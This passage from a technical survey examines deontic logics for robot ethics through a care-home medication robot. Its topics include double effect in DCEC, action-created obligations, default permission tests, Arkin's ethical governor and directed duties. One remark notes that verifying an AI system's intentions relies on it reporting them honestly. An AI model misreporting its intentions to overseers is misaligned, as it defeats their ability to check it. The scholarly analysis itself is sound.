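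F3 has the opposite weakness, because it permits too much. Most people would say that somebody who pushes a man in front of a trolley intends the trolley to hit him. DCEC has no rule that an agent who intends an end also intends its chosen means, so pushing him passes F3. The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of *triple* effect allows harm as a means if the agent does not intend it. A version of the test that dropped F4 to follow Kamm would permit the push.

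Govindarajulu and Bringsjord stated a fifth condition, F5, but did not formalise it. F5 requires that if an action has bad effects, the agent must prefer that the situation were different and that it did not have to act. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what the agent would choose if the facts were otherwise, and they considered such statements hard to compute. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) uses DCEC to model such conditionals.

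Applying the doctrine also requires access to a system's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must hit either a person or a dog. The cars have the same utilities and options, and both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other complies with the doctrine. An observer could not distinguish the cars by their behaviour in this case or by their utilities.

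An agent's utilities do not determine what it intends, because it can value something highly without intending it. Most people, for example, would value winning a million dollars but do not intend to win it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore require a "gray box", a system that reveals at least its intentions and the prohibitions it works under. A classical planner easily reveals its intentions because its goal is explicit. A system that reveals nothing could be asked what it intends, but then the check depends on it answering honestly.

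### Obligations that actions create

The usual alternative to the event calculus is the situation calculus, which John McCarthy introduced in 1963. A situation is a sequence of actions starting from an initial situation, *S*₀, and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing *a* in *s*. For each fluent, an axiom lists the actions that make it true or false, and the fluent keeps its value after any other action. This solves the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action does not change.

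In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) treat obligation as something that actions change. A fluent records which situations are acceptable relative to the current one, and something is obligatory if it is true in all of them. This is the ideal-state account from standard deontic logic, except that the set of ideal states changes as the agent acts. In their main example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to have it locked, and locking it creates an obligation to notify the manager.

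The design suits the medicine cabinet example. When the robot unlocks the cabinet at ten to eight, it acquires an obligation to have it locked again, and that obligation persists while the robot rides the lift and talks to residents. Kalala and colleagues state theorems that an obligation begins with the action that produces it, continues until something stops it, and stops when the required fact becomes true. They also extend regression, a procedure that takes a question about obligations after a series of actions and rewrites it, one action at a time, as a question about *S*₀.

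The treatment of how obligations end has two problems. First, an obligation ends when the required fact is true after the agent's next action, even if the fact was already true before. This works for locking the cabinet once, but an obligation to keep the front door locked all night would end as soon as the robot took a step and left the door locked. Second, the proof about stopping obligations also shows that the fact becomes false in every acceptable situation. Its opposite is then obligatory under the logic's definition of obligation, so a robot that has just locked the cabinet ought to have it unlocked. Making the fact false in at least one acceptable situation would be enough to end the obligation.

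Kalala and colleagues leave contrary-to-duty rules to future work, but an earlier design already covers them. *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2020) attaches conditional rules to actions instead of facts. A rule δ ⇒ γ means that an agent committed to doing δ ought to do γ, and variants require γ immediately before or after δ. From a set of rules, the method gives each course of action a score for how bad it is. For Chisholm's neighbours, telling them and then helping scores 0, not telling them scores 1 whether or not the agent helps, and telling them and then not helping scores 2.

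These ranks match those in the first table for the undelivered medicine, so the scores also give a robot with a broken loudspeaker no reason to deliver. The "immediately before" condition is also too narrow, because it excludes a robot that makes its announcement and then rides the lift before delivering.

Claßen and Delgrande then compile the scores into the ordinary action theory. A numerical fluent starts at 0 and rises with each bad action, and a standard planner looks for the plan that keeps it lowest. The number never falls, so it still counts past violations. This avoids the drowning problem, in which a logic stops representing an obligation once somebody has violated it.

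| | DCEC | Kalala and colleagues | Claßen and Delgrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obligation applies to | an agent's act at a stated time | a fact about the world | an act, or an act just before or after another |
| It begins and ends | as the designer's formulas specify | through the agent's actions | the rules are fixed |
| After a violation | conditional duties lead to new intentions | future work | the score rises, and the planner keeps further increases small |
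| Belief and intention | yes | no | no |

A designer who only needs one robot to follow its rules while planning could probably use the 2020 method without DCEC. Modelling deception, trust and double effect requires operators for belief or intention. The two designs could be combined, since Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that the situation calculus could replace the event calculus inside DCEC. The combined calculus could carry an obligation forward in time, which DCEC's rules do not do.

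### Meaning without models

In most of the logics covered so far, a model determines whether "the robot ought to bring the medicine" is true. DCEC has ordinary models for its first-order part but none for its operators. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds and hold that the rules of proof give the operators their meaning.

One rule lets a reasoner infer "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q*, another lets it infer *p* from "*p* and *q*", and there seems to be little more to know about the word "and". But for obligation, DCEC has only a rule for using it, the intention rule. No rule in the published lists derives an obligation from facts about an agent's options or their outcomes, so a designer has to supply every obligation as a premise. Some designers will count this as an advantage, since they can put in rules from any ethical theory.

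The lack of models causes practical problems because conditions F1 and F3 both require that something *not* be provable. In Åqvist's system E, a failed search for a proof yields a counter-model, which shows that no proof exists. In DCEC, a failed search might only mean that the prover stopped too soon, and because the calculus contains first-order logic, no program can settle every case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge this and hope that libraries of common proof patterns will help.

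Models would also let us check the rules. The 2017 paper allows any new operator that comes with suitable rules of inference, but gives no independent test of what is suitable. A single model in which a robot intends to deliver the medicine and the lift breaks down would have shown the problem with the execution rule.

### Uncertain reports

In the 2017 calculus, an agent either believes something or does not, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged that they had no way to handle uncertainty. A care robot often has to handle it. For example, the pressure mat may indicate that the resident is in bed while the camera shows an empty room.

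*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) addresses conflicting reports of this kind. In its example, a military squad must decide whether to destroy a former hospital that terrorists may be using and that may still contain civilians. Drones and a wall-penetrating radar send inconsistent reports to an "adjudicator" program, which applies the doctrine of double effect. The program uses the reports only for F2, the condition on net utility, and treats the doctrine's other conditions as settled.

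The adjudicator's beliefs have four levels of strength. At the first and weakest, it believes that at least one other agent believes the claim. At the second, believing the claim is more reasonable than withholding judgement. At the third, believing the claim is also more reasonable than believing the opposite. At the fourth and strongest, the adjudicator believes that every agent believes the claim. Other things being equal, a claim is more reasonable if more agents believe it.

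Counting agents is a crude measure, because three sensors with the same fault would count for more than one good sensor. The levels are also not probabilities, so the program cannot multiply them by utilities. F2 still requires a definite answer about who is in the building. For simplicity, the worked example uses a smaller calculus with operators only for belief and common knowledge. The paper's appendix specifies a fuller version of DCEC with graded beliefs.

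## If no rule mentions an action, may the robot do it?

A designer cannot list every action available to a care robot in a residential home, so the robot will eventually encounter something that no rule covers, such as a drawer. By the usual definition, P *p* = ¬O¬*p*, it may open the drawer if it has no obligation to leave it shut. But that obligation may be missing either because the designer thought about drawers and saw no need for a rule, or because the designer never thought about them.

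### Weak and strong permission

Von Wright separated the two cases in his 1963 book *Norm and Action*. An act is permitted in the weak sense if it is not forbidden. It is permitted in the strong sense if it is not forbidden and some norm applies to it, which roughly means that an authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. If a nurse tells the robot that it may enter room 4 when the resident calls, the robot has a strong permission to do so, while its permission for the drawer is weak at most.

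In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin used the distinction between weak and strong permission to examine the maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. In the weak sense of "permitted", the maxim is a tautology, because it means only that whatever is not forbidden is not forbidden. In the strong sense, it is false of any rule book with a gap. Either way, the maxim does not close the gap, so someone with authority has to adopt a further rule, which could either permit or forbid the actions the rules leave out. For a robot, that person may be a programmer who decides what the software does when a search through the rules finds nothing.

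### What a granted permission does

A grant differs from silence when a prohibition is already in force or arrives later.

Suppose the robot must not enter room 4 at night. If the resident calls at night, the ban still applies unless a rule grants permission to enter. Let *n* stand for "it is night", *c* for "the resident calls" and *e* for "the robot enters room 4". If the designer writes the rules as the plain conditionals *n* → O¬*e* and *c* → P *e*, a call at night yields both O¬*e* and ¬O¬*e*, a contradiction. To avoid this, the designer can put the exception into the ban, as *n* ∧ ¬*c* → O¬*e*, or use a logic in which one rule can override another.

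Suppose the home's director gave the robot permission to enter room 4, and a week later a night supervisor adds a rule that it must never go in. If the director had given no permission, the new rule would only fill a gap. Because she gave it, the two rules conflict, and the home has to decide which one prevails. Alchourrón and Bulygin regarded this as an important use of permissive norms. A permission in a constitution, for example, limits what a lower authority may forbid.

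David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, in *Permission from an Input/Output Perspective* (2003), turned these ideas into three formal kinds of permission:

- **Negative permission:** the obligations in force do not imply the opposite. This is weak permission.
- **Static positive permission:** the permission follows from an explicit grant together with the obligations. If the robot may enter when called, and must switch on its night light whenever it enters, then it may switch on the light when called.
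- **Dynamic positive permission:** forbidding the act would, together with the obligations, forbid something that is statically permitted. A ban on ever entering room 4 would forbid entering when called, so entering is permitted in this sense.

Static permissions are useful for guiding the robot, and dynamic ones for editing its rules. For example, an editing program could use the dynamic definition to warn the night supervisor that her new ban removes a permission the director granted.

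Even a strong permission may be of little use if other people can get in the way. Von Wright called a permission a right only if others must not hinder the permitted act, and a claim if they must make it possible. If a robot has only a permission to use the lift, a porter who blocks the door breaks no rule.

### Three tests that a robot could apply

Let Γ be the robot's premises, meaning its rules and the facts it has recorded, and let *a* be an action it is considering. Its program could apply any of these tests:

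- **No-ban test:** Γ ⊬ O¬*a*. The robot may act unless it can prove a prohibition.
- **Clearance test:** Γ ⊢ ¬O¬*a*. The robot may act only if it can prove that no prohibition applies.
- **Grant test:** a rule explicitly permits or requires *a*.

If Γ is consistent, every action that passes the clearance test also passes the no-ban test. The tests respond very differently when something is wrong with the rules or the prover:

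| Problem | No-ban test | Clearance test | Grant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the act | Allows it | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| The prover runs out of time | Allows it, if the program counts "no proof found" as "no proof" | Refuses it | Unaffected, if the program only searches a list |
| The rules contradict each other | Refuses every act | Allows every act | Allows the listed acts |

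The last row assumes standard deontic logic (SDL), where contradictory premises prove both O¬*a* and ¬O¬*a*. A robot could detect the contradiction by running the first two tests together, because no act can pass the clearance test and fail the no-ban test when the rules are consistent.

The 2006 proposal by Bringsjord and colleagues used the clearance test, at least if "permissible" has its usual definition. They wanted robots to perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible", with a proof for every meaningful action. They recognised that this makes a lot of work for the people who write the code. A hospital would have to classify specific medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context. Where the logic could not settle a question, the designers would give the people on call an interactive proof system for working it out. The word "meaningful"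 matters because a robot that needed a proof before each turn of a wheel would hardly move. Somebody has to decide which actions are too trivial to need a proof, and the robot may then do those by default.

The work on double effect seems to have used a different test. Its first condition, F1, is that the action is not forbidden, but the formula in the 2017 preprint by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, Γ ⊬ ¬O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬happens(action(*a*, α), *t*)), has one negation too many. Either of two one-symbol changes repairs it. Deleting the ¬ in front of O gives the no-ban test, and replacing ⊬ with ⊢ gives the clearance test.

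The evidence is mixed. In their trolley simulations, throwing the switch satisfied F1 although the paper describes no premise that throwing switches is allowed, which fits the no-ban test. But their informal version requires the action to be neutral or better in a hierarchy of actions, so somebody must have ranked it. They also require that an outside checker be able to assert ¬O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬φ) whenever that formula is true, which only the clearance test needs. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, later reworded the condition so that the agent must *believe* that the action is not forbidden. An agent with no belief about drawers would fail this version but pass the no-ban test.

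The choice matters more in their calculus, DCEC, than in SDL. The grammar in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* has an operator for obligation but none for permission, so a designer has to write a permission as the negation of an obligation to refrain. None of the published rules for the operators has such a negation as its conclusion, and DCEC has no counterpart to SDL's axiom that obligations never conflict, so even a duty to deliver the medicine does not prove that delivering it is permitted. Under the clearance test, a DCEC robot could therefore do little beyond what somebody had explicitly cleared.

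### One drawer, two defaults

Here is a rule book with a gap:

1. The robot must not enter room 4 at night.
2. The robot must give the resident of room 4 her tablet at ten in the evening.
3. If she calls, the robot may enter, even at night.

Her tablets are in her bedside drawer, which no rule mentions. At ten o'clock she calls.

If the robot may do anything no rule forbids, it goes in, opens the drawer and gives her the tablet. But the same default also lets it open the drawer at any other hour and for any purpose. Nobody foresaw that a tidying program might open the drawer to look for used cups and leave it open, so no rule forbids this. When it happens one afternoon, the resident, who has dementia, finds the tablets and takes a second dose.

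The remaining conditions of the doctrine of double effect would not help much. They weigh good and bad effects, but an open drawer would not affect the result unless a designer had already thought of it as a danger and given it a value.

If any action that no rule mentions is forbidden, the tidying program leaves the drawer alone. But at ten o'clock the robot enters the room, as it is permitted to do, and stops at the drawer because it may not open it. It has no permitted way to carry out its duty, so the resident does not get her tablet.

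In SDL, the robot can derive a permission to open the drawer from its duty to deliver, as it could for the locked medicine cabinet. This satisfies the clearance test without a rule about drawers. But the same derivation permits any action that is the only available means of delivery. If the drawer is locked and the robot can reach the tablets only by breaking the lock, it can prove that it may break the lock, provided that no rule forbids this. Letting duties permit their means therefore brings back some of the unforeseen harm that the forbidding default was meant to prevent.

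A forbidding default also needs a careful definition. If everything without a permission is forbidden, and the rules permit neither opening the drawer nor leaving it shut, the robot violates a prohibition whatever it does. Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues avoid this in *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (2025). In their logic, something is prohibited only if the rules do not imply permission for it but do imply permission for its opposite. An engineer could instead apply the default only to a fixed list of actions and always allow the robot to stay still. That works for the drawer, but not when the robot is supporting a resident halfway out of her chair, because staying still would leave her there.

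If the resident does not call, rule 1 forbids the robot to enter, but rule 2 requires a delivery that it can make only by entering. Neither default resolves this conflict, so somebody has to rank the rules.

Most designers would probably want different defaults for different kinds of action, such as allowing unlisted movements but forbidding unlisted contact with drugs. They would also want the robot to ask a nurse about the drawer before giving up. The rules must explicitly permit asking, or the forbidding default will prevent it.

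### Arkin's governor

The best-known design that forbids actions by default is the "ethical governor" for military robots, which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. He and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan presented a prototype in 2009. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and checks each proposal against constraints that people have drawn up from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Some constraints forbid force, for instance near a protected site, and others oblige the robot to use it against a particular kind of target.

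The governor permits an attack only if it breaks no forbidding constraint and at least one obligating constraint requires it. A further step checks that the expected harm to civilians and their property is proportionate. If the rules do not cover a target, the robot does not fire.

For lethal force, the governor removes the class of optional acts, so it forbids any attack that is not obligatory. This is stricter than any of the three tests, because even an explicit permission to attack would not be enough.

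The design suits weapons because a robot can almost always hold its fire, and a wrongful killing cannot be undone. A robot that holds its fire may fail to protect somebody, but its designers can accept some missed attacks in exchange for fewer unlawful ones. A care robot's omissions are harder to accept because the resident needs her tablet every evening, and a robot that leaves the drawer shut fails in the duty it was bought to perform.

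### The lift or the stairs

Suppose the home also keeps the resident's tablets in a cupboard on the ward, so the robot can get one from the drawer (*d*) or the cupboard (*k*). In SDL, its duty now implies only P(*d* ∨ *k*), which is equivalent to P *d* ∨ P *k*. At least one of the two is permitted, but the robot cannot prove which, so a clearance test blocks both.

People rarely use "or" like this when they grant permission. A nurse who says "You may take the lift or the stairs" means that the robot may take the lift and may also take the stairs, whichever it prefers. Philosophers call this free-choice permission. The obvious remedy is to add an axiom, P(*p* ∨ *q*) → (P *p* ∧ P *q*). Let *l* stand for "the robot takes the lift" and *x* for any other act, such as unlocking the front door at midnight:

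1. P *l* (premise)
2. P(*l* ∨ *x*) (from 1, because whatever follows from something permitted is also permitted)
3. P *x* (from 2, by the new axiom)

With the new axiom, permitting one action permits every action. Restricting the second step does not fully solve this. Entering a room is logically equivalent to entering it with the vacuum cleaner running or with it off. If the logic lets us replace a formula with an equivalent one, the axiom still lets us derive permission to enter with the vacuum cleaner running from permission to enter.

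Ciabattoni and colleagues avoid these results by treating an explicit permission as an entry in a list. They write △α if the formula α is itself in the list. A formula that follows from α, or is even equivalent to it, needs its own entry. They can then apply the free-choice principle only to entries. If the list permits "lift or stairs", the robot may take either, but a permission to take the lift does not add "lift or front door" to the list.

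They also apply this to a version of Ross's paradox, in which a permission to post a letter implies a permission to post it or burn it. This solves the paradox only partially. The list does not grow, but their logic also has implicit permissions, which the robot derives from the list. Whenever posting the letter is possible, an implicit permission to post it or burn it follows. In their example where it does not follow, nobody can post the letter. The implicit permission does no harm as long as the robot never treats a derived "or" as a free choice.

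A designer who only needs to record what the nurse said can avoid the problem by writing P *l* ∧ P *s*, with *s* for the stairs. It is harder to build software that translates her spoken "or" into that formula.

### Computing permissions

Defeasible deontic logic lets a stronger rule override a weaker one. Guido Governatori, Francesco Olivieri, Antonino Rotolo and Simone Scannapieco extended it to cover both kinds of permission in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2013). A strong permission comes from a permissive rule, which can also act as an exception to a prohibition. An action is weakly permitted if the reasoning engine shows that the rules do not yield an obligation to refrain from it. The language is simple enough for the engine to prove that a conclusion does not follow, as well as that one does. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the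 rule set, so an ordinary computer could handle a very large rule book.

In this language the designer can keep the night ban and the permission to enter as separate rules and declare the permission stronger, so that it defeats the ban when the resident calls. If the designer forgets to rank them, the engine derives neither a prohibition nor a strong permission. A robot would then go in under the no-ban test but stay out under the grant test. For the drawer, the engine would report only a weak permission, and the designer would still have to decide whether that is enough.

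Ciabattoni and colleagues built their logic for agents that may act only if a permission is explicit or follows from explicit ones. It extends the system F+(CM) from Åqvist's family and uses the list of explicit permissions to rank states. One state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every explicit permission that the other satisfies. φ is implicitly permitted given ψ if φ is true in at least one of the best of the states where ψ is true.

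Their case study is a robot at a traffic light that is red, green or flashing orange. The list has two entries. The robot may cross on green, and it may cross on green or orange if no vehicle is approaching from the right. The logic gives these results:

- On green, permission to cross follows.
- On red, it does not follow.
- On orange, with nothing known about other vehicles, it does not follow.
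- If the light is not red and nothing is coming from the right, it follows.

The result for red depends on the robot using something like the clearance test. Both entries are "if … then" formulas whose "if" part is false on red, so a robot that crosses on red satisfies both. In a model with only these two entries, where crossing on red is physically possible, crossing is among the best things to do on red and is therefore implicitly permitted. Permission fails to *follow* only because there are other models, such as those with a further entry that favours waiting. A programmer who checked only the two-entry model would let the robot cross on red.

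The fourth result is also limited, because the case study assumes only that crossing on green with a clear road is possible. To conclude that the robot may also cross when it sees an orange light and a clear road, the designer must add the assumption that this is possible too.

Besides explicit and implicit permission, the logic has a third kind, tacit permission, which an act has if it is not prohibited. By this definition, opening the drawer is tacitly permitted, and so is crossing on red, since the two entries do not imply that the robot may wait. Ciabattoni and colleagues warn that an agent should not act on tacit permission alone, and a robot that did so could cross on red.

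A permission can even turn into an obligation. In this logic, something is obligatory, subject to revision, if the rules imply that it is permitted but do not imply that its opposite is permitted. If the list has only the entry "if the resident calls, the robot enters", and the robot can enter, then it ought to enter when she calls. To give the robot a choice, the designer must also list staying out.

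Ciabattoni and colleagues use this feature to handle exceptions. One should not eat with one's fingers, but one should eat asparagus with them. In Åqvist's systems, these two rules imply that one ought not to eat asparagus, but in the new logic they do not. However, the example's assumptions leave out that a diner can eat asparagus with a fork. By the paper's own theorem, an explicit permission holds whenever the robot or diner can use it. If we add the fork, not using one's fingers becomes permitted for asparagus too, and the obligation to use them disappears. This is a defect for table manners, but it gives the right answer for room 4. If the list contains "stay out" and "if called, enter", the robot may do either when the resident calls, provided both are possible, and entering without any special reason remains prohibited.

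Keeping track of explicit permissions makes the reasoning harder. For F+(CM), checking whether a formula is valid is as hard as in propositional logic. Ciabattoni and colleagues proved that in the new logic it is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder. Some formulas are true only in models whose number of states grows exponentially with the length of the formula. They translate the problem into quantified Boolean formulas, for which solvers exist, but report no running times. A list with a few dozen entries may well be manageable, though nobody has shown this yet.

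*A logic for default deontic reasoning* treats obligations and permissions as extra rules of inference instead of using the operators O and P. The rules used to derive a line of a proof apply only if certain statements follow from the premises and others do not, and the line carries a record of both. The paper's first example is the religious norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, small leather boxes containing scripture, unless it is night. The record lists "it is night" as something that must not follow. In the care home, the record for "the robot may enter room 4" could list "the resident has asked for privacy" in the same way. A program could check each line separately, without searching the whole rule book again.

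The paper proves that its rules are complete for a *credulous* reasoner, one that accepts a conclusion if it belongs to at least one coherent way of applying the norms. It argues that a more sceptical reasoner would discard too many genuine obligations. This policy is risky for permissions. If the night ban and the permission to enter conflict and nobody has ranked them, the robot may enter under one coherent way of applying the norms and must not under another, so a credulous robot could pick the permission every time. It would be safer for the robot to accept a prohibition if it holds under at least one coherent way of applying the norms, but a permission only if it holds under all of them.

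## To whom does a robot owe its obligations?

If the robot does not bring the medicine, the resident has a complaint against it, or at least against the home. A visitor in the next room may be indignant but has no complaint of her own. If the resident told the robot at half past seven not to bother, she has no complaint either. The formula O *b* leaves all this out. Horty's operator and DCEC's obligation formula specify who must act, but not who can expect the act. Roth (2020), in *Directed Duty, Practical Intimacy, and Legal Wronging*, calls a duty "monadic" when its description covers only the agent who has it.

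A directed obligation is one that a party owes to another specific party. A robot needs to know who that other party is because, after a failure, it has to know whom to tell, who can release it from the duty, and who can demand an explanation. These may be different people.

### Duties and claims

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) found that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. He sorted them into four pairs, each connecting two parties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this description of the form of rights is widely accepted, although scholars dispute its details.

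| One party has | The other party has | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | The resident has a claim that the robot bring her medicine, and the robot has a duty to her to bring it |
| Privilege | No-claim | The robot has a privilege to use the lift, and the porter has no claim that it stay out |
| Power | Liability | The nurse has the power to give the robot a new duty, and the robot is liable to acquire one |
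| Immunity | Disability | The resident is immune from changes to her prescription by the porter, who has no power to make them |

One party's claim against another is the same relation as the other's duty to the first. A privilege with regard to a particular party is the absence of a duty to that party to refrain. *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights* (Markovich, 2019) explains this with Hohfeld's example of X, who owns a salad and contracts with Y never to eat it. X then has no privilege of eating the salad with regard to Y, but still has one with regard to everyone else. Y does not gain a right to eat it.

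Suppose the robot promises Mrs A that it will not vacuum the corridor before nine. If it vacuums at eight, it wrongs her but not Mr B, who never asked for quiet. The answer to "May the robot vacuum at eight?" therefore depends on which resident is considered. To avoid wronging anyone, the robot has to check its obligations to every resident.

Markovich credits the logician David Makinson with the observation that a person who acts without permission can expect a sanction, whereas a person who lacks the necessary power does not perform the act at all. If a porter without the power to cancel the robot's duty tells it that it need not bring the resident's medicine, the robot still has that duty, though the porter has not broken a rule about cancelling duties.

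### Operators with two names

Stig Kanger's theory of rights, the classic formal treatment, combined an undirected obligation operator, O, with an operator for "sees to it that". Its formulas named the agents who act but not the parties who hold the claims. *Obligations Directed from Bearers to Counterparties* (Herrestad and Krogh, 1995) calls this the loss of direction and attaches two names to O, one for the bearer of the duty and one for the counterparty.

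Let O[robot, resident] *b* mean that the robot owes it to the resident that *b*. Herrestad and Krogh defined an operator of this kind as a conjunction of two weaker ones. If *b* is "the robot brings the medicine", the first means that the robot has an obligation to bring the medicine, without specifying to whom. The second means that somebody owes it to the resident that the robot brings the medicine, without specifying who. They kept the weaker operators for cases in which it is uncertain whether there is a counterparty.

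The definition probably does not prevent the loss of direction, although Markovich accepts that it does. Suppose that the director of the home has ordered the robot to make the delivery, so the robot owes it to her, and that a nurse owes it to the resident to see to it that the robot makes the delivery. By inheritance, somebody owes it to the resident that the robot delivers. Both halves of the definition are true, so the robot owes the delivery to the resident. But nobody has given the robot a duty to the resident, who can release only the nurse.

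Markovich avoids the problem by treating the two-name operator as basic. In her models, every ordered pair of agents has its own set of acceptable states, and the logic for any one pair is SDL.

It therefore has SDL's problems too. Markovich acknowledges this and agrees with fellow logician Marek Sergot that they are "relatively benign" for the analysis of rights. They are more serious for the care robot. If it owes the resident the delivery, the announcement and the silence after a failure, the four sentences about the undelivered medicine contradict each other just as they did without the names. To avoid this, a designer would need a conditional operator for each pair, with a separate ranking of states behind it.

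### Conflicting duties to two people

The names do help when duties to different people conflict. The nurse's order and the pharmacist's ban, which contradict each other in SDL, become O[robot, nurse] *b* and O[robot, pharmacist] ¬*b*. Both can be true, because the states acceptable for one pair need not be acceptable for the other. They also do not cause deontic explosion, because the axiom behind it now combines only obligations to the same party.

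The same applies to the two residents in different wings who both need their medicine at eight. In the directed notation, the robot owes one delivery to Mrs A and the other to Mr B, and no rule combines them into a single duty that the robot cannot fulfil.

| | Undirected | Directed |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse and pharmacist | O *b*, O¬*b*: a contradiction | O[robot, nurse] *b*, O[robot, pharmacist] ¬*b*: consistent |
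| One resident who wants her medicine at eight and no visits before nine | O *b*, O¬*b*: a contradiction | O[robot, resident] *b*, O[robot, resident] ¬*b*: a contradiction |

As the second row shows, one person's incompatible requests still cause a contradiction. Even when the robot's duties are consistent, it may be unable to fulfill them all. The designer therefore has to rank the parties, perhaps by subject, with the pharmacist prevailing on doses and the nurse on timing. After the robot follows the pharmacist, its records still contain an unfulfilled duty to the nurse, and it can tell her so.

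### The daughter who asked

It is harder to say what makes somebody the counterparty. On the benefit account, which Herrestad and Krogh adopted, the counterparty is the person who benefits if the agent does its duty. On the claimant account, it is the person who can enforce the duty. The claimant account is closely related to what philosophers call the will theory, on which the right belongs to the person who controls the duty and so can waive it.

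Under the two accounts, the robot usually owes its obligation to the same person, but not always. Suppose the resident's daughter calls the home one evening and asks the robot to bring her mother's medicine at eight the next morning. The robot agrees while the mother is asleep, and she knows nothing about it. The mother benefits from the promise, but the daughter asked for it and received it.

Suppose first that the daughter rings back to say that she will visit at eight and give her mother the tablet herself. Most people would say that the robot no longer has to keep its promise. The benefit account has trouble explaining this, because the mother has not released the robot. A supporter could restrict the account to people whom the duty is *meant* to benefit. This sensibly excludes a night nurse whose round gets shorter, but the duty would still be owed to the mother.

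Suppose the daughter rings back and says that her mother should have no more tablets because they make her drowsy. The daughter can release the robot from its promise to her, but without some legal authority over her mother's care, she cannot waive her mother's claim to a prescribed medicine. So the robot had two duties with the same content from the start: a promise to the daughter and a duty of care to the mother.

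An undirected logic records both obligations as O *b*. When the daughter withdraws her request, a program that deletes the formula leaves the mother without her medicine if the daughter is misinformed, while a program that always keeps it brings a second tablet if the daughter has already given her one. With two directed entries, the program can delete the promise and keep the duty of care, which is fulfilled if the daughter has given her mother the tablet.

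The waiver account also has difficulty with a mother who has dementia and cannot validly waive anything, since it seems to imply that nobody owes her anything. Markovich notes that the law separates the capacity to have rights from the capacity to change them. Children and some people who lack mental soundness can have rights but cannot change them. German and Hungarian law have a distinct term for each capacity, while English terminology is less precise. A robot's records should likewise have separate fields for the person who holds a claim and the person who may act on it.

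Makinson had proposed an informal test for the legal case, in the spirit of the claimant account. For example, the robot's operator owes the resident a delivery if it is true that "if the delivery does not happen, then the resident has the power to start legal action". Makinson pointed out that the test has an absurd result when this conditional is read as an ordinary "if … then". Whenever the delivery does happen, the "if" part is false and the whole conditional is true, so anything that anybody does would count as a duty. Sergot objected that a person can sue anyone without having a claim, and will merely lose.

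Markovich replaces the power to sue with a further claim. One party owes another an act exactly when it is legally necessary that, if the first party fails to perform the act, the second has a claim against the courts that they make the first party provide compensation. This definition covers residents who cannot sue for themselves and cases that a public authority starts. It also specifies who can demand an account from whom.

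The formula still has to be changed before a robot could use it. Markovich gives "legally necessary" the logic S5, in which whatever is necessary in one possible state is necessary in all the states possible relative to it. Each duty is equivalent to a necessity, so it holds in all those states or in none. A promise could then never create a duty, nor could a release end one. The designer would have to make the necessity relative to a moment, so that it can change when somebody makes a promise or grants a release.

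*The Significance of a Duty's Direction* proposes a third account. When an agent owes a duty to somebody, it makes a difference how much its fulfilment matters to that person, in a way that is special to directed duties. On this account, a robot has a stronger reason to bring a tablet on time to a resident who frets about lateness than to one who hardly minds, even if the medical risk is equal. A robot that used this to order its round would need to find out how much each resident cares, and it might put those who complain most first.

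Philosophers have not settled how to explain directed duties. *Rethinking moral claim rights* (Valentini, 2023) cites one writer who doubts that any satisfactory account exists. It also cites Siegfried van Duffel, who thinks the will and interest theories are not rivals because each describes a different kind of right. The daughter's case fits van Duffel's view quite well. The will theory explains the promise, and the interest theory, which explains rights by what serves the holder, explains the duty of care.

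### Keeping a promise on record

Computer scientists who build systems of many interacting programs took a more practical approach. In 1995 the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi described social commitment as a relation between the agent who makes a commitment and the agent to whom it is made. The second agent gains rights, such as the right to check on the first and to protest if it fails. Munindar Singh turned commitments into records that programs can change, and his 1999 article *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* lists six operations on them.

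In the notation now common, C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome) means that the debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the outcome if the condition becomes true. The debtor can perform four of the acts:

- **Create:** the debtor makes the commitment.
- **Discharge:** it brings about the outcome.
- **Cancel:** it withdraws without having done so.
- **Delegate:** it passes the commitment to a new debtor.

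The other two belong to the creditor:

- **Release:** the creditor lets the debtor off.
- **Assign:** the creditor passes the claim to a new creditor.

This example repeats the daughter's request and adds a second robot and a nurse's contrary order. The condition *w* is that the resident is awake at eight.

| Time | What happens | Act | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | The first robot promises the daughter to bring the medicine if her mother is awake | Create | C(robot 1, daughter, *w*, *b*) |
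| 19:05 | The daughter says that from now on her mother can decide | Assign | C(robot 1, resident, *w*, *b*) |
| 7:15 | The first robot's battery is low, and the second robot takes over | Delegate | C(robot 2, resident, *w*, *b*) |
| 7:30 | A nurse tells the second robot not to bring the medicine, because a doctor is reviewing the prescription, and it accepts | Create | The same, plus C(robot 2, nurse, ⊤, ¬*b*) |
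| 7:31 | The second robot withdraws from the delivery and undertakes to tell the resident | Cancel, create | C(robot 2, nurse, ⊤, ¬*b*), C(robot 2, resident, ⊤, *told*) |
| 7:35 | It tells her that the medicine is not coming | Discharge | C(robot 2, nurse, ⊤, ¬*b*) |

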